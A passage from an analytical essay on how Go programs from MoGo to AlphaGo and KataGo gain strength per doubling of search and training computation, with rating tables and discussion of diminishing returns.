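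Spreading the search over a cluster also reduced the gain from added computation. In MoGo's best arrangement, each machine kept its own tree and shared its results for the most important positions several times a second. On 19 by 19, 32 machines beat one machine in 95.1% of games, or about 103 Elo points per doubling of machines. On 9 by 9, they won 75.9%, or about 40 points per doubling, and 32 machines were barely better than 16. A cluster whose machines only voted at the end of each move lost 94% of its 19 by 19 games to one that kept sharing results. A plot of strength against the number of processors therefore reflects the network and the parallel code as well as the search.

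This may be why reports from the period conflict. The *Forty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament* report, from November 2008, says MoGo's developers found that it improved with every increase in processors, up to an 800-node system, with no sign of a plateau. Many Faces of Go, which combined playouts with the knowledge of an older handwritten program, played worse on more than 32 cores. Its author, David Fotland, thought that so many playouts made the handwritten knowledge less effective. Many Faces still won all its games that day on 32 cores, though the copy of MoGo it beat had only two. MoGo could also have kept improving, as its developers found, while gaining less from each doubling.

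### Why more playouts stopped helping

The problem was the errors that all playouts share. Bourki and colleagues' capturing races show how hard those errors were to remove. A beginner can see who wins such a race by counting each block's liberties, the empty points next to it. In a playout, both sides often waste moves elsewhere, so the block with fewer liberties survives much too often.

They tested MoGo on two positions and averaged the results over more than a thousand runs. In one, Black had to play in the race at once, and MoGo with 1,000 simulations did so only 32% of the time. In the other, Black had already won the race by two liberties, and MoGo's share of good moves fell from 100% with 1,000 simulations to 58% with 30,000. Probably the program's built-in preferences still decided the move after a short search, and the misleading simulation results outweighed them after a long one.

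One obvious possible cause was RAVE, a shortcut that most programs used. It credits a move with the results of all playouts in which the same player made that move later, so the program learns quickly from few playouts. But some moves work only if played immediately. Martin Müller had published a position with only one good move, which Fuego never found because the move lost whenever it came later in a playout. RAVE did cause such errors, but when Bourki and colleagues switched it off, MoGo still failed in the capturing races.

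Next they gave MoGo a small specialised program, a solver, that could read the races correctly. They tried it in two ways:

- As advice, the solver added imaginary wins to the moves it recommended. In the position where Black had to act, good moves rose from 32% to 79%. In the race that Black had already won, they were no more common than before, at 51% with 30,000 simulations.
- As a filter, the solver rejected every playout whose result contradicted its own verdict, and MoGo replayed it until the two agreed. In the race that Black had already won, MoGo then chose well 93% of the time with 1,000 simulations and never with 30,000.

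The filter failed even though every playout now ended with the right winner in the race. In some playouts Black could have spent two unnecessary stones on the race, and the solver did not account for how those wasted moves affected the rest of the board. No version with a solver won more than half its games against plain MoGo. A similar situation also arose in a tournament in February 2010, where Fuego lost a game to Aya through a bad move.

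Huang and Müller later asked how widespread the problem was. They tested ten programs, including nearly all the tournament winners of the time, repeatedly doubling the playouts from 1,000 to 128,000. Their interest began with a 2010 game on the small board between a professional 4 dan and the version of Fuego entered in that event. The professional considered the game over by move 12, because both white groups were safe. Fuego kept estimating its chances at close to 50% for another thirty moves.

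In most of the fifteen positions with two such groups, most programs clearly overestimated Black's chance of winning, even with the largest number of playouts. Zen was the exception and judged most of the positions correctly. Its developers had described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge.

The 33 seki positions gave a similar ranking. Zen and Steenvreter solved all of them at their best setting, Many Faces 32 and Crazy Stone 30. Fuego, whose playouts contained no knowledge of seki, failed in about half of them. GNU Go, an older type of program that had gained little from extra computation, solved 29, far more than Fuego did with 128,000 playouts. In these positions, adding a little knowledge of seki to the playouts could help more than doubling the computation seven times.

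The researchers chose these 9-by-9 positions because they were hard for programs, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary games. But a full-sized game has room for several fights at once.

### Do games between copies of one program exaggerate the gain?

Bourki and colleagues expected their figures to overstate the benefit of extra search, because MoGo was playing itself. Two copies of a program misjudge the same positions, so those mistakes rarely decide the game between them, and the copy that searches further wins by playing better in other positions. A different kind of opponent may keep steering the game into positions the program misjudges.

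MoGo gained less from each doubling when Dailey tested it with GNU Go as the only opponent. Over nine doublings it gained 1,315 points, compared with 1,782 in the large study, where it mostly played other Monte Carlo versions. Dailey had expected some difference but was surprised that it was so large. The comparison isn't perfect, since GNU Go ran at level 10 in this test and at level 8 in the study.

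The exaggeration hardly changes the shape of the curve, though. Between the first stretch and the second, the gain per doubling roughly halved, from 266 to 144 points in the study and from 203 to 101 against GNU Go.

Experienced programmers made larger allowances. In *Go questions*, Laskos asked how much a doubling of speed was worth. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, estimated about 70 Elo points on 9 by 9 and 100 on 19 by 19 against other programs, and probably less against humans. An improvement of N points against Monte Carlo programs was usually worth only N/2 against GNU Go. He had sometimes measured a gain of 100 points against programs and then seen almost no change when the new version played people on the server KGS. Chess shows a similar gap. According to *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in its developers'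 own tests, but only 379 ahead on a list that compares many different programs.

Shared mistakes can also explain why a program levels off sooner against unrelated programs. Suppose that MoGo loses one game in twenty against GNU Go because it misreads a position however long it searches. Its win rate then can't exceed 95%, and its rating can't rise more than about 510 points above GNU Go's. Dailey's results would fit such a limit, since MoGo won 95% of games with 65,536 playouts and 94% with twice as many. But these rates come from only 500 and 259 games respectively, so noise could hide a further gain. Bourki and colleagues cite Hideki Kato, whose program reached a plateau against GNU Go.

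In the thread in which topazg took part, a user wrote that Many Faces was supposed to be 1 dan on an ordinary two-core computer and played at 2 dan against people on KGS with about six times the power, or 2.6 doublings. Coulom equated one grade with about 230 Elo points near 5 dan. If that also held at 1 dan, the program gained about 90 points per doubling. But nobody in the thread could say whether the 1 dan grade was a KGS grade.

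### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Grace used the MoGo and FatMan curves, and a newer one for Pachi, to estimate how much of the progress in Go programs came from faster computers and how much from better programs. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. On the curves, each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank with further doublings. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy with half its computing power about 65% of the time. Grace concluded that hardware could account for around half of all progress.

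The estimate depends heavily on how many Elo points make up a stone. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months and each doubling added 100 points, hardware contributed about 67 points a year. That is about half a stone if a stone is worth 130 points, but less than a third if it is worth 230, Coulom's figure for strong amateurs.

A more serious difficulty is that all three curves come from Monte Carlo programs, while the leading programs for much of the three decades were handwritten. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of possible research projects that refers to Grace's work, warns that such estimates become less valid over longer periods, because the effect of a small change in hardware may not predict the effect of a large one. Half may be about right for the years after 2006, but it is surely too high for the 1990s, at least if it means running the same program faster.

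Hardware also helped in a way that no such curve can show. Brügmann's 1993 idea needed thousands of random games for every move, and researchers made little use of it for ten years. If cheaper computation made the method worth trying, some of the improvement that Grace attributes to better programs is also due to hardware.

### Was the obstacle Go, or the method?

Monte Carlo programs stopped short of professional strength. In August 2008, St. John (2008) relayed news in *computer Go* that MoGo had beaten Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. By the time of Coulom's posts, professionals were giving the best programs about five stones, which Coulom put at more than 1,000 Elo points. *Computer Go* records that Crazy Stone later played an even match against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, and won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match.

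Coulom expected that even a Crazy Stone running a million times faster would not beat professionals, and added, "We need better algorithms." A million-fold speedup is twenty doublings, which at a steady 100 points each would add 2,000 points, twice the gap to professionals. Coulom must therefore have expected an average gain of less than 50 points per doubling against humans. Bourki and colleagues' last measurement on the full board also suggests a gain below 100 points. At a constant 60 points per doubling, closing a gap of 1,000 points takes about 17 doublings, or roughly 100,000 times the computation. If the gain halves against unfamiliar opponents, it takes 33 doublings. Diminishing returns did keep these programs below professional level, in the sense that nobody could have bought enough hardware to reach it.

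On the full board, the obstacle was the Monte Carlo method itself. It failed on positions that were not hard by Go standards. Beginners could read the capturing races, a low-dan amateur could keep both white groups alive, and GNU Go solved most of the seki positions using knowledge that predated Monte Carlo programs. Programs with better-informed playouts did well on the same tests with the same number of playouts. The curve also flattened in the same way when a program used the method to play Havannah, a game with quite different rules.

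The later record supports this, with some reservations. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest ratings on the Computer Go Server. It shows slow progress on 19 by 19 from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump in 2016, when programs with neural networks arrived. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, which makes the jump look more sudden than it was, and the graph doesn't hold hardware constant. On 9 by 9, the new programs improved on the old ones much less. The Monte Carlo programs may already have been fairly close to perfect play on that board, in which case some of the flattening there was due to the game itself, which left little room to improve.

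## What happened to the gain from extra thinking once programs used neural networks?

AlphaGo relied less on playouts than the older Monte Carlo programs did. If those programs levelled off because all their playouts shared the same errors, AlphaGo should have kept gaining from extra computation during play at ratings where the older programs had nearly stopped improving.

### AlphaGo on 1 GPU and on 280

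Silver and colleagues compared fourteen versions of AlphaGo that all had two seconds a move but ran on different hardware or with different numbers of search threads. Search threads run at the same time on a shared tree. Each one follows a line of moves to a new position, sends that position to the networks and receives their estimates.

| What changes | Search threads | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain per doubling |
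|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 1 | 8 | 2,203 | |
| | 2 | 8 | 2,393 | 190 |
| | 4 | 8 | 2,564 | 171 |
| | 8 | 8 | 2,665 | 101 |
| | 16 | 8 | 2,778 | 113 |
| | 32 | 8 | 2,867 | 89 |
| | 40 | 8 | 2,890 | 71 |
| GPUs, one machine | 40 | 1 | 2,181 | |
| | 40 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| | 40 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| | 40 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 |
| GPUs, cluster | 12 | 64 | 2,937 | 16 |
| | 24 | 112 | 3,079 | 176 |
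| | 40 | 176 | 3,140 | 94 |
| | 64 | 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

The gains are calculated from the ratings, per doubling of threads in the top block and per doubling of GPUs below it.

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, is rated 2,908 on this scale, and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan on KGS, is rated 1,929. So the weakest versions of AlphaGo were about one amateur grade above the best of the older programs, and the strongest was 260 points above Fan Hui. In the thread rows, the gains shrink from 190 points to 71. A sharp transition at professional level would instead make them grow as the ratings approached 2,900.

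In the GPU rows, adding a second GPU produces a jump of 557 points, which takes the program from strong amateur level most of the way to Fan Hui's. The thread rows cover almost the same range, from 2,203 to 2,778, in four steps of at most 190 points, so the jump comes from the hardware and not from anything special about that level of play. While a position waits for the policy network, AlphaGo uses placeholder probabilities from a much simpler model. With 40 threads queuing for a single GPU, it presumably relied on them most of the time. A version that used only the placeholders was rated 2,077, not far below the one-GPU version's 2,181.

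Fan Hui's rating falls between those of the versions with 8 and 64 GPUs, where each doubling adds 16 points, the smallest gain in the table. The next step adds 176 per doubling. Neither figure is very reliable, because spreading a search over many machines has its own drawbacks, as MoGo's developers had found, and the cluster results are noisy. The version with 176 GPUs has a higher rating than the version with 112 but won only 36% of their games, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 57%. From 8 GPUs to 280, AlphaGo gained 278 points in 5.1 doublings, or 54 per doubling.

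MoGo had gained about 60 points per doubling at 256,000 simulations a move. AlphaGo's curve was flattening too, but at a strength more than 1,500 points higher, if MoGo was about as strong as Pachi. The comparison slightly understates AlphaGo's gain, because MoGo's figure comes from doubling the number of simulations, with nothing lost to communication between machines.

### How much of the jump was machinery?

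In the published tournament, AlphaGo's cluster had a rating of 3,140 and Crazy Stone, running on 32 processors, had 1,929. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written just before the March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that much of this gap came from hardware. He wrote that hardware alone had raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between amateur and professional play, and that the one-GPU version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

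Brundage added that the older programs in the comparison were already out of date. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which also used neural networks, had climbed two or three grades within months to a solid 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, reportedly because it too used neural networks.

"Slightly stronger" meant 252 points above Crazy Stone, an expected score of 81%, even though AlphaGo had only two seconds a move and Crazy Stone had five. A bigger problem is that the split between method and hardware depends on a single GPU. If the one-GPU version represents the new method on ordinary hardware, the method accounts for 252 of the 1,211 points and the extra hardware for 959. Using the two-GPU version instead changes the split to 809 and 402.

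Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone run on a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's. Nobody seems to have tried it, but Coulom's own estimate of 100 points per doubling against other programs allows a rough calculation. Going from 32 processors to the 1,202 in AlphaGo's cluster takes 5.2 doublings, which would raise Crazy Stone to about 2,450, almost 700 points below AlphaGo. The true shortfall would probably have been larger, because the gain per doubling would have shrunk as processors were added and Crazy Stone would not have benefited from the cluster's 176 GPUs. By this estimate, the difference in method accounts for somewhat more than half of the original gap between the two programs.

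Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo on a single machine, with five seconds a move:

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The two networks together add 1,433 points. That overstates the effect of the method, because the version without networks used none of the eight GPUs and was far weaker than Crazy Stone, a well-developed program of the same type. The table shows that the value network and the playouts worked better together than either did alone. They made different errors, so averaging their estimates cancelled part of both.

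Later programs are much stronger evidence that method mattered, because they played better on less hardware. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a tournament in which every program had five seconds a move. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, ran on 48 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) and was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 and was rated 5,185. Part of the improvement came from network design. When the researchers trained different designs on the same games and gave each the same thinking time, a deeper type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The merged network also took less computation, so some of that second gain came from searching more positions in the same time.

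In 2018 ELF OpenGo needed only one GPU to beat top professionals. Zitnick, Gong and colleagues, who built the program, report that it won all twenty games against four players ranked between third and thirtieth in the world, including Shin Jin-seo. It took 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time.

Brundage's point about hardware still matters for how sudden the progress looked. If DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, the same algorithm running on faster computers might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single leap.

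### Past the best humans

The ratings in AlphaGo's hardware table stop well below Lee Sedol's, which Brundage put at around 3,500. AlphaGo Zero's results go far above that level. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the cluster that beat Fan Hui. With five seconds of search, the same network reached 5,185, so search added 2,130 points.

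The number of doublings that took is harder to estimate. During training, an earlier and smaller network ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi, ran 16,000 a second. Five seconds therefore probably allowed 10,000 to 80,000 simulations, or 13 to 16 doublings, at an average of 130 to 160 points each. That average covers the range from professional play to far above the world champion, and the two end points alone can't show how the gain per doubling varied in between.

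Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, collected ratings that permit a comparison between the old and new methods at different amounts of search:

| Program | Simulations per move | Points above GNU Go | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 10,000 | 231 | |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 869 | 192 |
| AlphaZero | 800 | 2,099 | |
| AlphaZero | 16,000 | 3,139 | 241 |

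AlphaZero gained somewhat more from each doubling than Pachi did, but the networks had a larger effect by raising playing strength at every level of computation. With 800 simulations, AlphaZero was 1,230 points stronger than Pachi with 100,000. Wang and colleagues used several methods to estimate AlphaZero's human rating with 800 simulations. Their estimates ranged from 3,174, which is about the top 300 in the world, to 3,813, which is nearly the best. The figure of 241 points per doubling therefore covers a range that includes champion level, but it is again only an average.

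*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) tested whether extra thinking still helps when searches run much longer than those used in training. Its program, MuZero, searches by predicting the consequences of each move with a network instead of using the rules of the game. In training, it searched for about 0.1 seconds a move. When given up to 10 seconds, a hundred times as long, it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. Both programs kept getting stronger at Go across those 6.6 doublings of thinking time.

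On Atari video games, MuZero improved only slightly with more search, levelled off at about 100 simulations and then got a little worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that MuZero predicts those games less accurately than Go. If they are right, more search stopped helping for much the same reason as in the Monte Carlo programs.

*ELF OpenGo* (2019) measured the gain most directly, by playing two copies of the program against each other and giving one twice as many rollouts (here the same as visits), with counts from 800 to 25,600. With White, the copy with more rollouts won 80–90% of games, which corresponds to 250–400 Elo points. With Black it won only 55–75%, or 35–200 points, and its share of wins shrank towards 50% as the counts rose. The researchers concluded that the program had a ceiling as Black but not as White.

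Another reading is that White had an advantage that grew with the quality of play. The komi of 7.5 points may be too generous, and stronger players make better use of it. Suppose playing White is worth w rating points and doubling the rollouts is worth d. The copy with more rollouts then leads by d + w as White and by d − w as Black, so the average of the two leads is the gain from doubling. This gives roughly 225 to 300 rating points at the low end of the experiment and roughly 125 to 200 at the high end, where Black's lead has almost gone. The gain shrinks but remains substantial for both colours. Another test used an earlier version of the network on one side, so that the players no longer shared blind spots, and found a gain of about 200 rating points per doubling.

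### KataGo's rating at each number of visits

The best evidence on human level comes from FAR AI, an AI safety research group. Its researchers trained programs to beat KataGo with unusual play, and wanted to know how strong KataGo was in human terms. Few professionals play formal matches against it, so Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through a chain of other results, on the scale of Go Ratings, Coulom's ranking of professionals:

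1. ELF OpenGo's first version had won all twenty games against top players with 80,000 visits a move. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it about 400 points above the top rating of 3,845, at 4,245.
2. The final version was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395.
3. A KataGo network of 2019 strength was slightly better than that version at 1,600 visits, so they gave it the same rating at 80,000.
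4. Extending that network's curve as a straight line, they estimated that it loses 834 points between 80,000 visits and 1,600.
5. KataGo's strongest well-tested network of 2022, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against the older one at 1,600 visits. That put it another 823 points lower, at 2,738.

An error anywhere in this chain moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The assumption about ELF OpenGo is the least certain, because a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a win rate of 83%. As a rough check, a slightly older network without search ranked between 31st and 35th on KGS, among some of the leading European players.

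*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later used the same scale and the same KataGo network, and gives a rating at 4,096 visits.

| Visits per move | Estimated human rating | Gain per doubling | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,738 | | weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | 108 | top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 4,500 | 240 | over 600 points above the best human |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | 208 | over 1,200 points above the best human |

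Without search, the network plays like a weak professional. With eight visits, it ranks among the world's top 500 players. If its rating rises evenly between 8 and 512 visits, it matches the best human at about 80 visits, which a modern computer completes in a fraction of a second.

At first sight, the table shows a sharp jump near human level. A doubling of visits adds 108 rating points among ordinary professionals, 240 on the way through champion level and 208 beyond it. Extrapolating from only the first three doublings would have predicted a rating of about 3,700 at 512 visits, which is about 800 points too low.

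But the bend depends on the number of visits, not on reaching champion level. Wang and colleagues plotted the same curve for several KataGo networks of very different strength, and the lines had similar shapes, one above another. If reaching champion level made the curve steeper, a weaker network would need many more visits to reach the steep part. The first few visits add little because a search with eight visits can examine only a handful of moves and will usually play the network's first choice anyway.

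The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues trained provides a second check. It replaces KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, the design used in language models, and is much weaker for the same number of visits. They estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536. (FAR AI's project page, *Vision transformer*, gives 3,877 for 32,768 visits, a difference too small to matter here.) The highest rating any human had ever held was 3,877, so the program passed it within this one doubling, which added 111 points.

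Three programs therefore pass the best human at very different visit counts, and can be compared at that level of strength. The visit counts are interpolated from the ratings.

| Program | Visits needed to match the human record | Gain per doubling around that point |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | about 85 | 240 |
| KataGo, network of 2019 strength | about 7,000 | 148 |
| Transformer program | about 36,000 | 111 |

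The more visits a program needs to reach champion level, the less it gains there from extra thinking. If something about champion-level Go made extra thinking more valuable, all three programs should show a large gain at that level. The middle row is the weakest evidence of the three, because its slope comes from the straight line that Wang and colleagues extended to 80,000 visits. But ELF OpenGo fits the pattern. If its curve had the same slope, its experiment ran from about 3,400 to 4,150 on the human scale, and its gains were shrinking as it passed the best players.

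None of these curves covers the whole human range. KataGo's modern networks play at professional level without any search, so their curves include no amateur-level play. AlphaGo's results with different numbers of search threads run from strong amateur to professional level, and the gain declined there too. The evidence for levels below strong amateur comes from older programs.

The human ratings are also based on games between programs, which tend to exaggerate the benefit of search. But Tseng and colleagues also tested the transformer program against people. They ran it with 65,536 visits and 64 search threads, which made it faster but weaker. Above 5,000 visits, each additional thread lowers KataGo's rating by about two points, so they reduced their estimate of the program's rating from 3,974 to 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, usually giving its human opponents between one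 and six handicap stones, and rose to ninth place on the server.

They also paid two professionals to play it. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4 dan. Li won the first with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. He agreed to avoid it in the second. Three games are enough to confirm professional strength, but too few to distinguish a rating of 3,850 from one of 3,600. None of these ratings apply against opponents trained to exploit a program's blind spots.

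KataGo has improved since these measurements. *Modeling Elo ratings for KataGo 18b and 28b networks* (2024) fits results from two newer networks with a formula based on the logarithm of the visits. The formula assumes that each network gains a constant amount per doubling, so the fit can't show whether that gain changes as visits increase. In March and April 2026 the KataGo project released two more strong networks, and it soon began using one of them for self-play. If they follow the earlier pattern, their curves of strength against visits are higher but have much the same shape, at least until play is perfect and can't improve further.

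A better network can also greatly reduce the computation needed during play. The network of 2019 strength needs 1,600 visits to reach a rating of about 3,560, while the 2022 network needs about 34, by interpolation. Each visit takes the 2022 network nearly five times as much computation, about 33 billion operations instead of 7 billion, but the total per move still falls from roughly 11 trillion operations to 1.1 trillion. The additional training therefore had the same effect as a little over three doublings of thinking time.

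## Does strength rise smoothly with the computation spent on training?

A network that learns Go by self-play can progress from random moves to play that no human can match in a single training run. If its strength rose sharply near human level, a plot of strength against training computation would be steeper there.

### AlphaGo Zero, from random moves to past AlphaGo Lee

AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, after three hours it was capturing stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After about 36 hours its rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

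Hours are a fair stand-in for computation here because the machines and the size of the network didn't change, and every self-play move took 1,600 simulations. The second day therefore used about as much computation as the first. Hours from different runs can't be compared directly. For example, AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, while KataGo's 2019 run never used more than 28 GPUs.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as "emergent" because small increases in training time led to large improvements, followed by plateaus. Some of that shape comes from plotting the rating against hours on a linear axis. A program that gains 500 points each time its training time doubles gains 500 points between hour 1 and hour 2 but only 20 between hour 36 and hour 37, so its rating appears to rise sharply and then level off.

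AlphaGo Zero's gain per doubling of computation did fall, however. Its first run went from beginner level at hour 3 to AlphaGo Lee's level at hour 36, which is a rise of at least 3,000 points in 3.6 doublings, or more than 800 points per doubling. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games and used about 24 times the computation that the first run had used by hour 36, or 4.6 more doublings. It ended at 5,185, which is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, or about 320 per doubling. The true gain from training was smaller, because the final rating comes from games with five seconds a move, while the ratings during the first run came from games with 0.4 seconds. The slope therefore became flatter somewhere between beginner level and far above champion level. These milestones are too far apart to rule out a short steep stretch in between.

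### KataGo's rating by GPU-days

The KataGo project published much more detailed records of its run from December 2019 to June 2020. Its developers rated dozens of networks from the run by playing them against each other at 1,200 visits a move. They raised the number of GPUs from 28 to 36 on day 14 and to 46 on day 38, so the table uses GPU-days instead of days. The GPU-days and the gains are calculated from the project's figures.

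| Day of self-play | GPU-days so far | Network | Rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 21 | 6 blocks | −1,184 | |
| 1.75 | 49 | 10 blocks | −280 | 740 |
| 7.5 | 210 | 15 blocks | 512 | 377 |
| 15.5 | 446 | 20 blocks | 959 | 411 |
| 38.5 | 1,279 | 20 blocks | 1,293 | 220 |
| 117 | 4,890 | 40 blocks | 1,687 | 204 |
| 145.5 | 6,201 | 40 blocks | 1,690 | 9 |
| 157 | 6,730 | 40 blocks | 1,919 | 1,940 |

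A block is a group of layers, so more blocks make a deeper network. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and placing the best human on it takes some guesswork. The developers describe their first serious run, in February 2019, as reaching a level "just barely superhuman". The next run, in June 2019, overtook it after three and a half days, at a rating of about −100. Wang and colleagues' chain of estimates would place the best human much higher, near 1,200, because it puts a KataGo network of 2019 strength, searching 1,600 visits, about 300 points below the human record.

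The conclusion holds for any position between those two. The gain was 740 points per doubling below that range, about 380 to 410 through most of it, and a little over 200 at the top of the range and above it. The only possible sharp transition is the small rise from 377 to 411, which coincides with a switch to a larger network.

The curve has a sharp step, but it comes far above human level. Between days 117 and 145.5 the best network barely improved. It then gained 229 points in eleven and a half days, a rate of more than 1,900 points per doubling of computation. The developers had lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of games changes the network. A high rate helps a network learn quickly but keeps it from settling, and lowering the rate late in training brings out strength that had built up without showing in the ratings. Someone who saw only the ratings might have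 thought that the network had reached its limit and that a breakthrough then raised it.

Wu saw another jump in strength when a larger network replaced a smaller one in a shorter experiment, in which the program searched 600 playouts on every move of self-play. Wu suspects that the smaller network had memorised too much of its early data and was playing below its potential.

### One network size or many?

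Gains per doubling shrank when the network stopped growing. The 20-block network, which continued to train alongside the larger ones, gained 220 points per doubling up to day 38.5, then 127 up to day 78 and 112 up to day 117. The best network in the run kept gaining about 200 points per doubling because it was by then a larger one.

That comparison favors large networks because it gives both sides equal visits, and the 40-block network needs about twice the computation per visit. On day 117 it was 158 points ahead of the 20-block network. According to an estimate on the website of KataGo's later public run, doubling the speed of play is worth roughly 150 to 250 points, so with equal thinking time the larger network would have had little or no lead. After the learning rate was lowered, its lead at equal visits was 274 points, enough to make up for its slower search.

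A small network's limit also depends on the games it learns from. The 10-block network had a rating of −280 when it stopped generating games. The developers went on training a network of the same size on games played by its larger successors, and it reached 300, a gain of 580 points with no extra computation during play.

### Reaching the same strength with less training

Different training methods can need very different amounts of computation to reach the same strength. The best-known case is KataGo, which needed roughly a fiftieth as much as ELF OpenGo. Wu also estimates that it needed a tenth as much as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained for years. To find out which techniques reduced the computation, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time. The last column shows how many times as much computation KataGo needed to reach the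 same strength without that technique.

| Technique left out | What it does | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search effort | Searches deeply on a quarter of turns and quickly on the rest | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unusual moves, then removes the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Spreads information about the whole board through the network | 1.60 |
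| Reply prediction | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score prediction | Trains the network to predict who will own each point, and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Go-specific knowledge | Mainly tells the network about liberties, ladders and safe areas | 1.55 |

KataGo's network needs many finished games to learn to judge who is winning, since each game supplies only one result. It also needs deep searches to learn to choose moves, because a shallow search seldom improves on the network's first guess. These needs compete for computation, so KataGo searched only some turns deeply, learned only from those, and searched the others briefly to finish more games. At first it averaged 225 playouts a move, compared with ELF's 1,600.

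Ownership prediction gets more information out of each game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, that corner can be identified from a record of who owned each point at the end, but not from the result alone.

If the six factors multiply, the techniques together cut the computation about ninefold, or a little over three doublings. Much of the remaining saving presumably came from training small networks first. Wu also found that three of the techniques helped little early in training but more later. A better method can therefore make the curve of strength against computation steeper as well as shift it.

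Dividing each rating loss by the corresponding slowdown gives another estimate of the slope, between 165 and 265 points per doubling. Wu says these short runs ended at a strength similar to that of human professionals, so strength did not climb unusually steeply at that level either.

Training continued to become more efficient, with KataGo's 2020 run learning 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as its June 2019 run. A table in the *AutoGo* tutorial on building a Go program lists 464,000 hours of GPU or TPU time for AlphaGo Zero, 12,000 for KataGo and, provisionally, 3,000 for AutoGo itself in 2026. These comparisons are rough because the chips and the programs' final strengths differ. Jang, who wrote AutoGo, says in Dwarkesh's interview that work which once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computation.

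Some newer methods learn less efficiently. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero without any search. The program learned to predict the result of each possible move directly, and after five months on seven GPUs it reached a level they describe as comparable to AlphaGo's. That is about 2.9 GPU-years, twice KataGo's figure in 2019, though QZero used slower consumer cards. A program can therefore learn to play Go well without searching during training, but searching seems to reduce the computation needed.

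### The public run and the switch to transformers

KataGo's current training run began in November 2020, continuing from the previous one. By November 2026, more than 1,500 volunteers had contributed 106 million training games, about 25 times as many as the June 2019 run produced. Their hardware varies too much to calculate the total computation from the number of games, so the gain in strength per doubling of computation over these six years is unknown.

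Several of the improvements needed little or no extra self-play. In March 2026 an outside contributor released a strong 28-block network, trained with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) mostly on the project's existing games. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists a six-block network that may match or beat many of the project's old ten-block ones at equal visits. The six-block network uses about a seventh of the computation per visit by Wu's rough measure, the number of blocks times the square of their width.

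The large network of April 2026 is a different kind of improvement because it has 40 wider blocks and, by the same measure, each visit takes about three times as much computation as with the 28-block network. If doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 points, the large network has to be roughly 250 to 420 points stronger at equal visits to match the 28-block network at equal thinking time. The developers called it very strong but did not say how much stronger it was at equal thinking time.

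In July 2026 KataGo added support for transformers, which its developers described as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. They began switching self-play to transformers in August. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reports much stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and at nearly the same speed. The gain therefore came from a better network design rather than more computation during play. Two years earlier, Tseng and colleagues' transformer had been far weaker than KataGo's usual networks at equal visits, so the gain also depended on how KataGo's developers trained the new design. In September the developers suspected that training problems were still holding the transformers back.

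Each of these changes altered how much strength KataGo gained from a given amount of computation, so its rating has risen much more since 2020 than it would have with the original method and the same computation.

### Hex, where the ceiling is known

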